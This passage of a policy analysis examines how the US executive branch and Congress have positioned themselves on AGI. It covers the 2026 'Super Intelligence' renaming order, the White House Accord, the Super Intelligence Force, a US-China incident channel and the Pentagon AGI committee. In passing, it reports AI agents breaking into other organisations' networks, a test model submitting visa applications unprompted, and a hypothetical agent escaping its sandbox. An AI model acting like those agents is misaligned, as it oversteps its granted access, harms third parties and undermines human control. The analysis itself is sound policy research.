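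This explanation fits the dates poorly. Republicans promised to repeal Order 14110 in July 2024, more than a year before Sacks and Krishnan wrote their posts. Their scepticism may be older than the posts, but the platform's stated objections were about innovation and left-wing ideas, not AGI timelines. Support for deregulation is also weak evidence of what someone believes about AGI, because a person who expects it within three years and fears that China will build it first may want fewer rules for the same reason Sacks did.

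A change of allies explains more of what happened in 2025. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who was closely involved in Trump's transition, had called his meetings with Biden's officials "absolutely horrifying". He mainly feared that they would keep AI in the hands of a few large companies and stifle start-ups. Axios observed at the handover that Biden had talked to some technology executives, while Trump was letting them help to staff his government. The new officials dropped the word "safety", which their allies associated with Biden and large incumbents, but kept most of the testing done under that name. They still cared about terminology in September 2026, when Trump issued an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence".

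The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that under both Biden and Trump, the US government acted as "chief enabler" of American companies in a race to AGI. The aim of staying ahead of China survived the change of president, and Krasner treats such persistence as one sign of a national interest. But the aim also suited the companies, so we can't tell from its survival whether officials or companies were driving policy. The institute's argument also leaves out the reporting duty that Biden imposed on the largest developers and Trump removed.

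Neither explanation accounts for the June 2026 order, since the president was the same and several of his most powerful allies opposed it. Scientific American called it a "fundamental shift" from the hands-off approach, while the Congressional Research Service described it as a continuation of voluntary testing with more attention to security. Both descriptions are accurate, because testing stayed voluntary while the White House became much more involved. The change was that officials now had to deal with a model that could break into important systems. Sullivan had also chosen to work on cyberattacks and other concrete dangers while setting aside existential ones, so officials with very different expectations of AGI could support similar tests.

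The hidden framework might also show whether beliefs about AGI have changed. If the NSA measures only models' ability to hack, as the order's text suggests, the administration has responded to one dangerous ability. If it also measures whether a model can automate the development of other models, as Biden asked the institute to do in 2024, officials are again preparing for something closer to AGI.

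## The 2026 US order renaming AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new name the same legal meaning as the old one, so "Super Intelligence" covers a bank's credit-scoring software as well as GPT-6 Astra. The new name therefore does not show that the US government expects machines far more capable than people, or believes that it has them, though the term might suggest this to a reader who knows the research literature. The administration's other actions in those weeks are better evidence of its expectations. Trump signed a safety pledge with six companies, created a task force, and agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to set up a channel for AI incidents.

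### From the UN speech to the order

According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, Trump called for the new name in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September because, he said, the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The next day Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used the term at the UN Security Council. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), Kratsios argued that AI would bring economic growth and scientific discovery, and that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. He also described American work on testing models, coordinating cyber defences and acting against harmful uses.

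Xi's state visit began that day and ended on 25 September. On 29 September Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them, and signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". He announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October.

The White House gave a grander reason for the name than Trump did, arguing in a fact sheet that it conveys what the technology can now do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* offers a political explanation. AI had become unpopular, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. If Trump chose the name to improve the technology's reputation, it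 is not evidence of a forecast about AI.

### The text of Order 14434

The order has four short sections and never mentions AGI. In the first section, Trump claims that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence. He writes that, as they improve, they "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". This is the closest the order comes to a forecast, and it includes no date or test.

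Section 2 directs agencies to use the new terms in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It exempts statutes, and agencies need not rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants. The law firm Arnold & Porter told companies in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes very little for now, since it puts no duties on private parties and has no penalties. The firm still advised them to word bids and filings carefully, because under the order the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Trump went further on 8 October, when he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

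Section 3 defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes this as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so a spam filter that learns from examples qualifies.

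Trump justifies the name in section 1 by the abilities of a few frontier systems, but applies it to all of AI in section 3. This mismatch makes official statements harder to interpret. In October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the new Force, said Trump wanted a group to ensure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence", according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. To AI researchers, that would mean a race to build machines that far surpass people, but in the order's terms it meant American leadership in AI generally, which presidents of both parties have wanted for years. Only capital letters distinguish the two meanings in writing, and listeners can't hear those in an interview.

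The order also doesn't specify a term for AGI. The Pentagon committee that Congress created in 2025 keeps "artificial general intelligence" in its mandate, because the order cannot alter a statute. An official writing about AGI in a new report has to use either that term, which contains a word the president wants to abolish, or "Super Intelligence", which now also covers ordinary AI such as spam filters.

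### The search for a new definition

Trump intended the borrowed definition to be temporary. He gave Kratsios, also his assistant for science and technology, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the abilities described in section 1. Kratsios also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, list the laws that would need amending, and recommend further steps for the executive branch.

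The order gave Kratsios until 28 November to send the proposal to the president. It is unclear whether he met the deadline, because the order did not require anyone to publish the proposal. Only Congress can change the definition in the statute, but section 3 allows a later presidential action to replace the order's own definition. Trump could therefore change what agencies mean by the word without a vote in Congress.

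A definition that followed section 1 closely would have to separate systems that only "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" from those that do more. Officials would then have to decide how capable a machine must be to count as "super". Depending on where they drew the line, the result could be close to an official definition of AGI, and it would be far better evidence of a US position than the name.

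Wiley also expects the proposal to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws behind federal AI research and standards. Software that only finds tumours in scans is AI under the present definition, but a narrower definition might exclude it because it automates one discrete task. If Congress put that narrower definition into existing laws, a research programme or a set of standards for "AI" might no longer cover the software. The simplest way to avoid this would be to keep the old definition for most laws and add a separate one for the strongest systems, but then the government could hardly claim that everything it used to call AI is "Super Intelligence".

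### The Accord's four layers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long and has the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump signed too. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

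1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that models do not break into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
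4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two executives from the defence software company Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign. It is odd that Microsoft did not sign, because it had already agreed to let CAISI test its models.

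The first layer adds biology, chemistry and unintended behaviour to the cyber abilities in Order 14409. Biden's officials had also wanted these areas tested. The additions are partly explained by incidents in 2026, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Trump's signature is therefore evidence that the White House accepted loss of control as a practical problem, at least on the scale of an agent hacking another company's network.

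An auditor who checks whether controls operate "as intended" is checking them against the company's own intentions, so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. None of the four layers sets a level of ability at which a company must stop training or withhold a model.

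It is hard to tell how much the companies shaped the terms. Republic World reports that technology executives had suggested slowing frontier development because of the risk of losing control. If they wanted a slower pace, they did not get it, because the four layers do nothing to slow development. But their companies avoided new legal duties, and they were already doing part of what the Accord asks, since developers routinely test their own models and publish safety assessments. The signatories also called for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" to adopt the four layers, and wrote that it might make sense to turn them into law over time, which would hold their competitors to the same requirements. Drafts of the text would help show who proposed what.

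### What happens if a company breaks the promise

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". No court can enforce it as it stands, but Arnold & Porter describe several ways it could be enforced indirectly. Regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for unfair or deceptive practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act if a listed company misled investors about its commitments. Customers could write the four layers into contracts, and courts and insurers could come to treat them as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed.

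These routes punish deception about a voluntary promise more readily than they punish a company for openly giving the promise up. If a listed company falsely tells investors that an outside auditor has approved its controls, the SEC can pursue it. If the same company announces that it is leaving the Accord because the audits take too long, it has told the truth. A company under pressure from a faster competitor may well choose to leave.

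Defenders of the Accord think that companies will keep it without being compelled, or that compulsory rules would be worse. At its launch, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as he had in Paris in 2025 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump argued that regulation would hold the United States back in its competition with China, and said he was already seeing "tremendous self-policing". Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. Treasury Secretary Bessent told Axios that responsibility lay with the people at the labs. He also called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful.

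Clayton expected rules to emerge from dialogue, as they had in other industries. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he pointed to risk management at the Federal Reserve and at the SEC, which he once chaired. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

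American stockbrokers have such an organisation, but the comparison leaves out its legal power. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. It can fine or expel them, and the SEC oversees its work and approves most of its rules. Dialogue shapes those rules, but brokers can't simply opt out of them. A similar body for AI would need an act of Congress to have the same power, which is close to what critics of the administration were asking for. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Another Democrat, Representative Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise.

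Trahan's objection applies even if the companies are sincere. A later president could abandon the Accord and dissolve the Force as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's order. A self-regulatory scheme set up by statute would be harder to remove.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Four officials lead the Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton is the chair, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes their earlier careers and mentions no AI research in any of them. Clayton was a federal prosecutor and chaired the SEC, and Ferguson was Virginia's solicitor general. Michael was chief business officer at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen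 Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded.

Vance, Bessent, Wiles and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The outside participants include David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. By then the Force must give Trump a report on the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. It must also examine threats to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and the emergency services. Trump can extend the Force's term or transfer its work to an agency.

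Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relies on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the charter keeps industry as the main manager of AI risks and has the Force recommend improvements under existing legal powers. But the charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a duty would be narrower than the one in Biden's Order 14110 but would restore compulsory reporting, which Trump had abolished.

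At the October meeting the members divided up practical work and, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to develop a way for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). Kupor handles critical infrastructure, and Ferguson handles law enforcement and consumer protection. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord. The Department of Labor handles effects on jobs, which would be central to any plan for AGI.

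The Force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Clayton told CNBC that Sacks, who co-chairs the council, will lead a risk study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The choice of Sacks matters because he was sceptical in 2025 that AGI was near. He may have changed his mind since, but Trump could have chosen someone with less of a record on the question.

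The leaders of the Force took a harder tone with the companies than the charter suggests. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports their warning that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate repairs or a refusal to take responsibility. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force cannot impose penalties, and Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Both agencies can act only if a company has broken an existing law. If no law requires a company to report an incident, the Force must rely on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

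### Clayton's case for being first

"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal*. He argued that falling behind would increase known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries, and that the leader would be better able to deal with them. Clayton treats winning the race as a way to become safe, whereas supporters of fast AI development often treat safety as something to be sacrificed in the race.

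The argument works well for cyberattacks. A country with the strongest model for finding software flaws can find and repair those in its own power grid and banks before a rival has the same tool. Order 14409 gives operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models for the same reason.

Clayton's argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. If no one can yet control a very capable system, the country that builds it first is also the first to face an accident. Clayton can answer that a rival might be more careless, and that the leader gains experience others lack. But this assumes the leader uses its advantage to be careful, and he does not say when it should slow down or what the United States must be first to achieve.

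Trump's own estimate of the American lead also weakens the claim that any delay would let China win. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after Xi's visit he put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If he is right, a compulsory 30-day test before each release would use up about a twelfth of a one-year lead. The loss would not grow with each model, because companies could train the next one while officials tested the last. A government with such a lead can accept that much delay. Opponents of compulsory tests can reply that nobody can measure the lead precisely, or that 30 days would soon become 90, but both objections are weaker than the claim that any delay would let China win.

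### The dialogue with China

The US and China published nearly identical sentences about what Trump and Xi had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents". A day later, China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews printed the two versions together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Washington said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while Beijing said "in November 2026".

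*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House said Trump and Xi had also agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Chinese officials did not use the term in their statement, and the state news agency kept "artificial intelligence" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026). Either Xi agreed to something more limited than the White House described, or Beijing did not think the agreement worth keeping.

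The deal's published sentences do not define an incident, limit any model or provide for inspections, but the channel would still be useful. If an American company's agent escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered an attack. A call could stop them from retaliating for an accident. Agents had already broken into other organisations' systems in 2026, so both governments could want such a channel without expecting AGI.

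The two leaders described the subject differently. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. After the visit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to China. An incident channel is compatible with these positions because it does not require either side to slow down or share a model. It is also consistent with Kratsios's objection at the Security Council to international structures that might constrain innovation.

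### The position implied by text, speech and institutions

The five questions that a position on AGI would answer get different answers from each kind of evidence.

| Question | Order and Accord | Speeches and posts | The Force and the China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the government expect AGI? | It expects AI to keep improving, with no date and no mention of AGI | AI may be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", again with no date | It expects more hacks, breaches and loss of control over models |
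| Does it want AGI? | It wants more capable AI | It wants the United States to have the most capable AI | Unclear |
| Who should build it? | Private companies | Private companies | Private companies, which also manage most of the risk |
| Is it a race? | The order praises American leadership but names no rival | Yes, against China | Yes, though with a channel to the rival for emergencies |
| What limits apply? | Voluntary controls that may become law | None that would slow the companies | Existing law, and perhaps a duty to report incidents |

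In September, Trump gave the name "Super Intelligence" to all existing AI and left the harder question to an adviser. An administration that wanted to declare AGI imminent could have defined the term by ability instead, but the text alone supports only a weak conclusion.

Trump's speeches are not reliable as forecasts. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, but WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that he had also called fears about it a "hoax". He may think that AI will transform the economy without ever escaping human control. Or he may adjust his words to his audience, which was easy when voters worried about AI and investors were excited by it. He is consistent only in saying that the United States leads China and must keep its lead.

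The administration's institutions suggest more concern than its speeches do. If it really considered the fears a hoax, it would have little reason to study "model control" or to arrange emergency contacts with Beijing. But nearly all the tasks it assigned concern things AI had already done by October 2026, such as breaking into networks and contacting government agencies without permission. Nobody on the Force is assigned to estimate when AI will match people at most cognitive tasks, or to decide what the government should do then. Most likely, officials were preparing for more incidents like those they had just seen and had no agreed view on AGI.

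## The US Congress: from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to a Pentagon committee

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a national programme to build AGI before China could. Thirteen months later Congress took a much smaller step, passing a law that required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI and prepare for it. Members of Congress could vote for the committee without believing that AGI was near or that the government should pay companies to build it, whereas the proposed programme made little sense without both beliefs.

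### What the Commission recommended

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to examine how economic ties with China affect national security. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its 12 members, who can only advise. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* makes 32 recommendations. The first of the ten that members considered most important was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

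The Commission proposed that Congress authorise and fund large multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the Secretary of Defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that ranks defence orders. A supplier must fill a DX order before any other, so if the AGI project and a hospital chain wanted the same servers, the hospitals would have to wait. The system is based on the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make AI companies report their training plans.

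The recommendation has no budget, lead agency or safety conditions, and its definition of AGI is inconsistent. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that merely equalled the best mathematicians would meet the first standard and fail the second, so officials could not tell from the definition when the project had succeeded. (The first published version had "usurp" where the current one has "surpass", as MeriTalk's report from the time shows.)

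The Commission also did not specify who would own the resulting AGI. In the original Manhattan Project, companies such as DuPont built and ran factories under contract, but the government owned the factories and the bombs. A contract that simply paid a company to build AGI faster could leave the company in control of it.

### What the hearings and the report said about AGI

The Commission's AI chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), draws on a hearing on 1 February 2024. The Commission's transcript of the hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), covers panels on Chinese technology products in the United States, military uses of AI and quantum technology, and commercial uses of new technologies. Several witnesses came from think tanks, including RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the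 Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Commissioners Jacob Helberg and Michael Wessel chaired the hearing, and neither mentioned AGI in his opening statement. Helberg came closest when he described AI as "a factory for intelligence" that could solve any puzzle. He argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China in technology rather than merely match it. China has four times as many people, so if its workers became as productive as Americans, its economy could be four times as large. This argument applies to technology generally rather than to AGI specifically.

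Helberg also asked Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, how the United States should respond to China's military use of AI. Stokes recommended improving American capabilities, slowing China's most dangerous uses, and shaping international rules, sometimes together with China. The Commission's proposal covered only the first of these aims, on a scale that Stokes had not suggested.

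The finished report mentions AGI only where the Commission recommends racing to it. The chapter's evidence is about AI in general, and much of it shows the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Industry insiders had told *The New York Times* that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman had put the gap at two years. Other analysts thought that by June 2024 two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4 by some measures. The chapter shows that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to use it in industry and war, but contains no evidence that the Chinese government was trying to build AGI.

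Helberg nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The Commission's published evidence did not establish this claim, but classified evidence for it may exist. The members had also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex. The briefing topics that they made public include Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese surveillance from the air and space, but not AI, and the public list is incomplete.

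The chapter also contains errors that suggest nobody with technical knowledge checked it carefully. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These errors weaken the claim that the recommendation rests on expert advice, though they do not refute the recommendation itself.

### Who proposed it, and their business ties

All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how strongly each supported the AGI programme. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had "put this idea on the table".

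Kuiken had worked in Congress for two decades, including as national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, who appointed him to the Commission (ChinaTalk, *The China Commission's Report*). His profile at the Hoover Institution, where he is a visiting fellow, describes him as a consultant to leaders in AI, defence and investment. He advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt founded, and sits on an Anthropic advisory council on national security. Anthropic announced the council in August 2025, so his seat on it cannot explain a proposal from 2024. Because the profile is undated, it is unclear whether he was already consulting when the proposal was made.

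Critics more often mention Helberg, then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military and could expect to gain from more spending on military AI. Readers needed to know about this conflict of interest. But if Kuiken's account is right, a colleague introduced the idea, Helberg promoted it, and ten other commissioners accepted it. Trump later gave Helberg a senior post in the State Department.

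AI, cloud and data centre companies would have gained most directly, since the Commission named them as recipients of the money. That alone does not show that any of them asked for it. Schmidt's views also make it harder to attribute the policy simply to funders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI because China might see the project as a bid for permanent dominance and sabotage it.

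### The Commission's defence and the objections

Kuiken told Axios that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be the "first mover". His case did not depend on proof that China was racing. He had advised his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. Two months after the Commission published its report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, which made his warning look sensible. In May 2025 he went further, saying of China, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (Washington Times, 2025).

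The assumption is reasonable as a precaution, since a government that waits for certainty may act too late. But no evidence could count against it, because if spies found a secret Chinese project, that would confirm it, and if they found nothing, that would be taken to mean the project was well hidden. Critics of the report recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it did, and the United States built up its own arsenal in response. DeepSeek's success showed that Chinese companies were close behind, but not that the state had an AGI programme.

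In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a vice president at the think tank who had helped the Pentagon set up its AI office, said a Manhattan Project makes "perfect sense" if the only aim is to keep the American lead. But he said it might also spur China to race, which would make the world less stable. Stopping all development until researchers know how to control AGI could let another country take the lead. Mitre did not forecast when AGI would come. At a minimum, he wanted officials to understand what AI could do, so that it would not surprise them.

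When Axios asked Kuiken about loss of control, he replied that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". His reply concerned who should have AGI and did not address whether anyone could control it. He accepted that there were risks and said people would have to confront them along the way. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair by then, did not think the Trump administration was completely against regulation, and worried more about complacency while China surged ahead.

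### Senator Rounds's bill

The Pentagon committee had a different origin. In May 2024, four senators, including Schumer and the Republican Mike Rounds, published a plan for AI legislation. They noted that people disagreed about what AGI was, and asked Senate committees to define it better and to assess how likely and how dangerous it was. Rounds was therefore interested in AGI before the Commission made its recommendation, and his later bill is closer to the senators' plan than to a Manhattan Project.

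The idea of a race was still common in Congress. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described its rogue machines as a form of AGI. He then said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025).

Rounds introduced S. 2604, which would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon, on 31 July 2025. Under the bill, a system needed only "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" to count as AGI.

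This is a much lower bar than the Commission's. A system that outperformed people at nine tasks in ten would be AGI for Rounds but not for the Commission, which required success at every task. The word "potential" lowers the bar further, because a system might qualify before anyone had shown that it could do the work.

The proposal then became part of the annual defence act. Negotiators from the two chambers published a compromise text in December 2025, which became law on 18 December. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that an earlier version of the act had kept Rounds's definition. The table compares the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), with the two earlier proposals.

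| | Commission, November 2024 | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Acquire AGI first | Prepare the Pentagon to adopt AGI and defend against it | Prepare the Pentagon for AI beyond anything that exists, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | Better than the best people at every task | Potential to match people at most cognitive tasks | None |
| Rivals | The United States must win a race | The committee studies their path "towards the goal" of AGI | The committee studies "any pursuit" of AGI |
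| Money | Multiyear contracts for companies | The committee considers loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments | The committee estimates the resources needed |
| Human control | Not mentioned | Ethical and policy guardrails | Guardrails, human decision-making and ways to override AI |

Rounds's wording took for granted that adversaries were trying to build AGI, while the final law leaves the committee to find out whether they are. The law also omits his list of ways to finance AGI, the part of his bill that came closest to the Commission's programme.

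Without a definition, the committee can decide what AGI means. It could adopt Rounds's wording, but then its members might have to say whether models such as GPT-6 Astra already qualify. Or it could avoid the question by writing only about "advanced" AI.

The new name, "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", made the subject of AGI less conspicuous, but reporters still noticed it. In December, DefenseScoop ran the headline *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the committee's work to members of Congress without mentioning AGI.

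### Members, tasks and deadlines

The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee together. The other members named in the law are:

- the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau
- the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget
- the chief digital and AI officer

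The under secretary for research, Emil Michael, has also been a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force since October 2026. The Secretary of Defense may add members only from the Pentagon and the innovation centres it works with. The law gives no seats to the Departments of Commerce or Energy, although both test AI models. Congress created this military body to plan for AGI but no equivalent for the economy or civilian government.

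The committee has six tasks:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any existing system, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI.
2. Forecast the development of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time periods.
3. Assess what adversaries might do with AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
4. Analyse how advanced AI would affect military operations, training and commanders.
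5. Develop a strategy for using such AI, with limits that keep people appropriately involved in decisions and able to override the systems.
6. Study the threat from adversaries' use of AGI and other advanced AI, and prepare defences.

The second task comes closest to requiring an official US forecast of AGI. Under Section 1535, the Secretary of Defense had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and the committee must meet at least every three months until it expires at the end of 2027. The report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon may put some of it in a classified annex but must publish the rest.

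### What the committee has done

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon set up the committee on time. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public material by 30 June 2026 showing that it existed or had met. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced it since, but the law does not require an announcement, so the committee may have been working in private.

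The Pentagon could also comply without doing much. A committee that started on time might meet only three or four times before its report was due, and Congress gave it no staff or budget. Its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that the members may delegate the work to subordinates who write an acceptable report and leave the difficult disagreements for later. This outcome is not inevitable, since similar committees have helped the Pentagon modernise its software and plan for autonomous systems.

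At least one senator, the Republican Jim Banks, pressed the Pentagon further. On 3 March 2026, he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. His questions, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), are more precise than those in the law. He asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that it improves itself rapidly and gives one country a lasting lead, whether Chinese leaders are aiming for this, and whether the United States could detect a secret data centre from its power use, cooling or chip deliveries. He also asked how China regards the opportunities and risks of AGI. Helberg and Krishnamoorthi had spoken of several of these questions as settled.

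The Pentagon's priorities may conflict with the committee's work. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" to target anything that slowed the spread of AI. Under the law, adoption should be "risk-informed", but officials who work for Hegseth will decide the details.

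Some members of Congress wanted a more lasting arrangement. An amendment to the next defence act, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would have made the Pentagon's AI office responsible for preparing for AGI. That office has its own staff and does not expire in 2027.

### Why only one proposal became law

Nobody involved seems to have given a full public explanation, but the differences between the proposals suggest several.

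The first is procedural. The Commission could only make a recommendation, and someone in Congress would have had to turn it into a bill, find the money and win votes for it. When its members promoted the idea in February 2025, Congress was busy with a large budget bill. Rounds, by contrast, sat on the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the defence act. Congress passes that act every year, and few members would vote against more than 1,200 pages of military policy because it created one small committee.

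Cost probably also mattered. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres, more than fifteen times as much. If private investors were willing to invest that much, supporters of a government programme had to explain what public money would add. They could have argued for government control of the result or stronger security against spies, but the Commission had argued mainly for speed.

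The administration did not want a state project either. Trump's officials preferred to remove obstacles for private companies, and David Sacks doubted that AGI was near. But the administration liked the comparison with the Manhattan Project, and in November 2025 Trump used it for the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to scientific research but is not meant to build AGI.

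The committee, by contrast, appealed to people who disagreed about whether AGI was coming. A senator who expected it within three years could see the committee as overdue preparation, while one who thought AGI was hype could see it as an inexpensive way to check. The committee also avoided Mitre's objection, because a Pentagon study is much less likely to provoke China than a declared race. The provision's passage is therefore good evidence that Congress thought AGI worth studying, but weak evidence that most members expected it.

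## China: what its plans say about general AI

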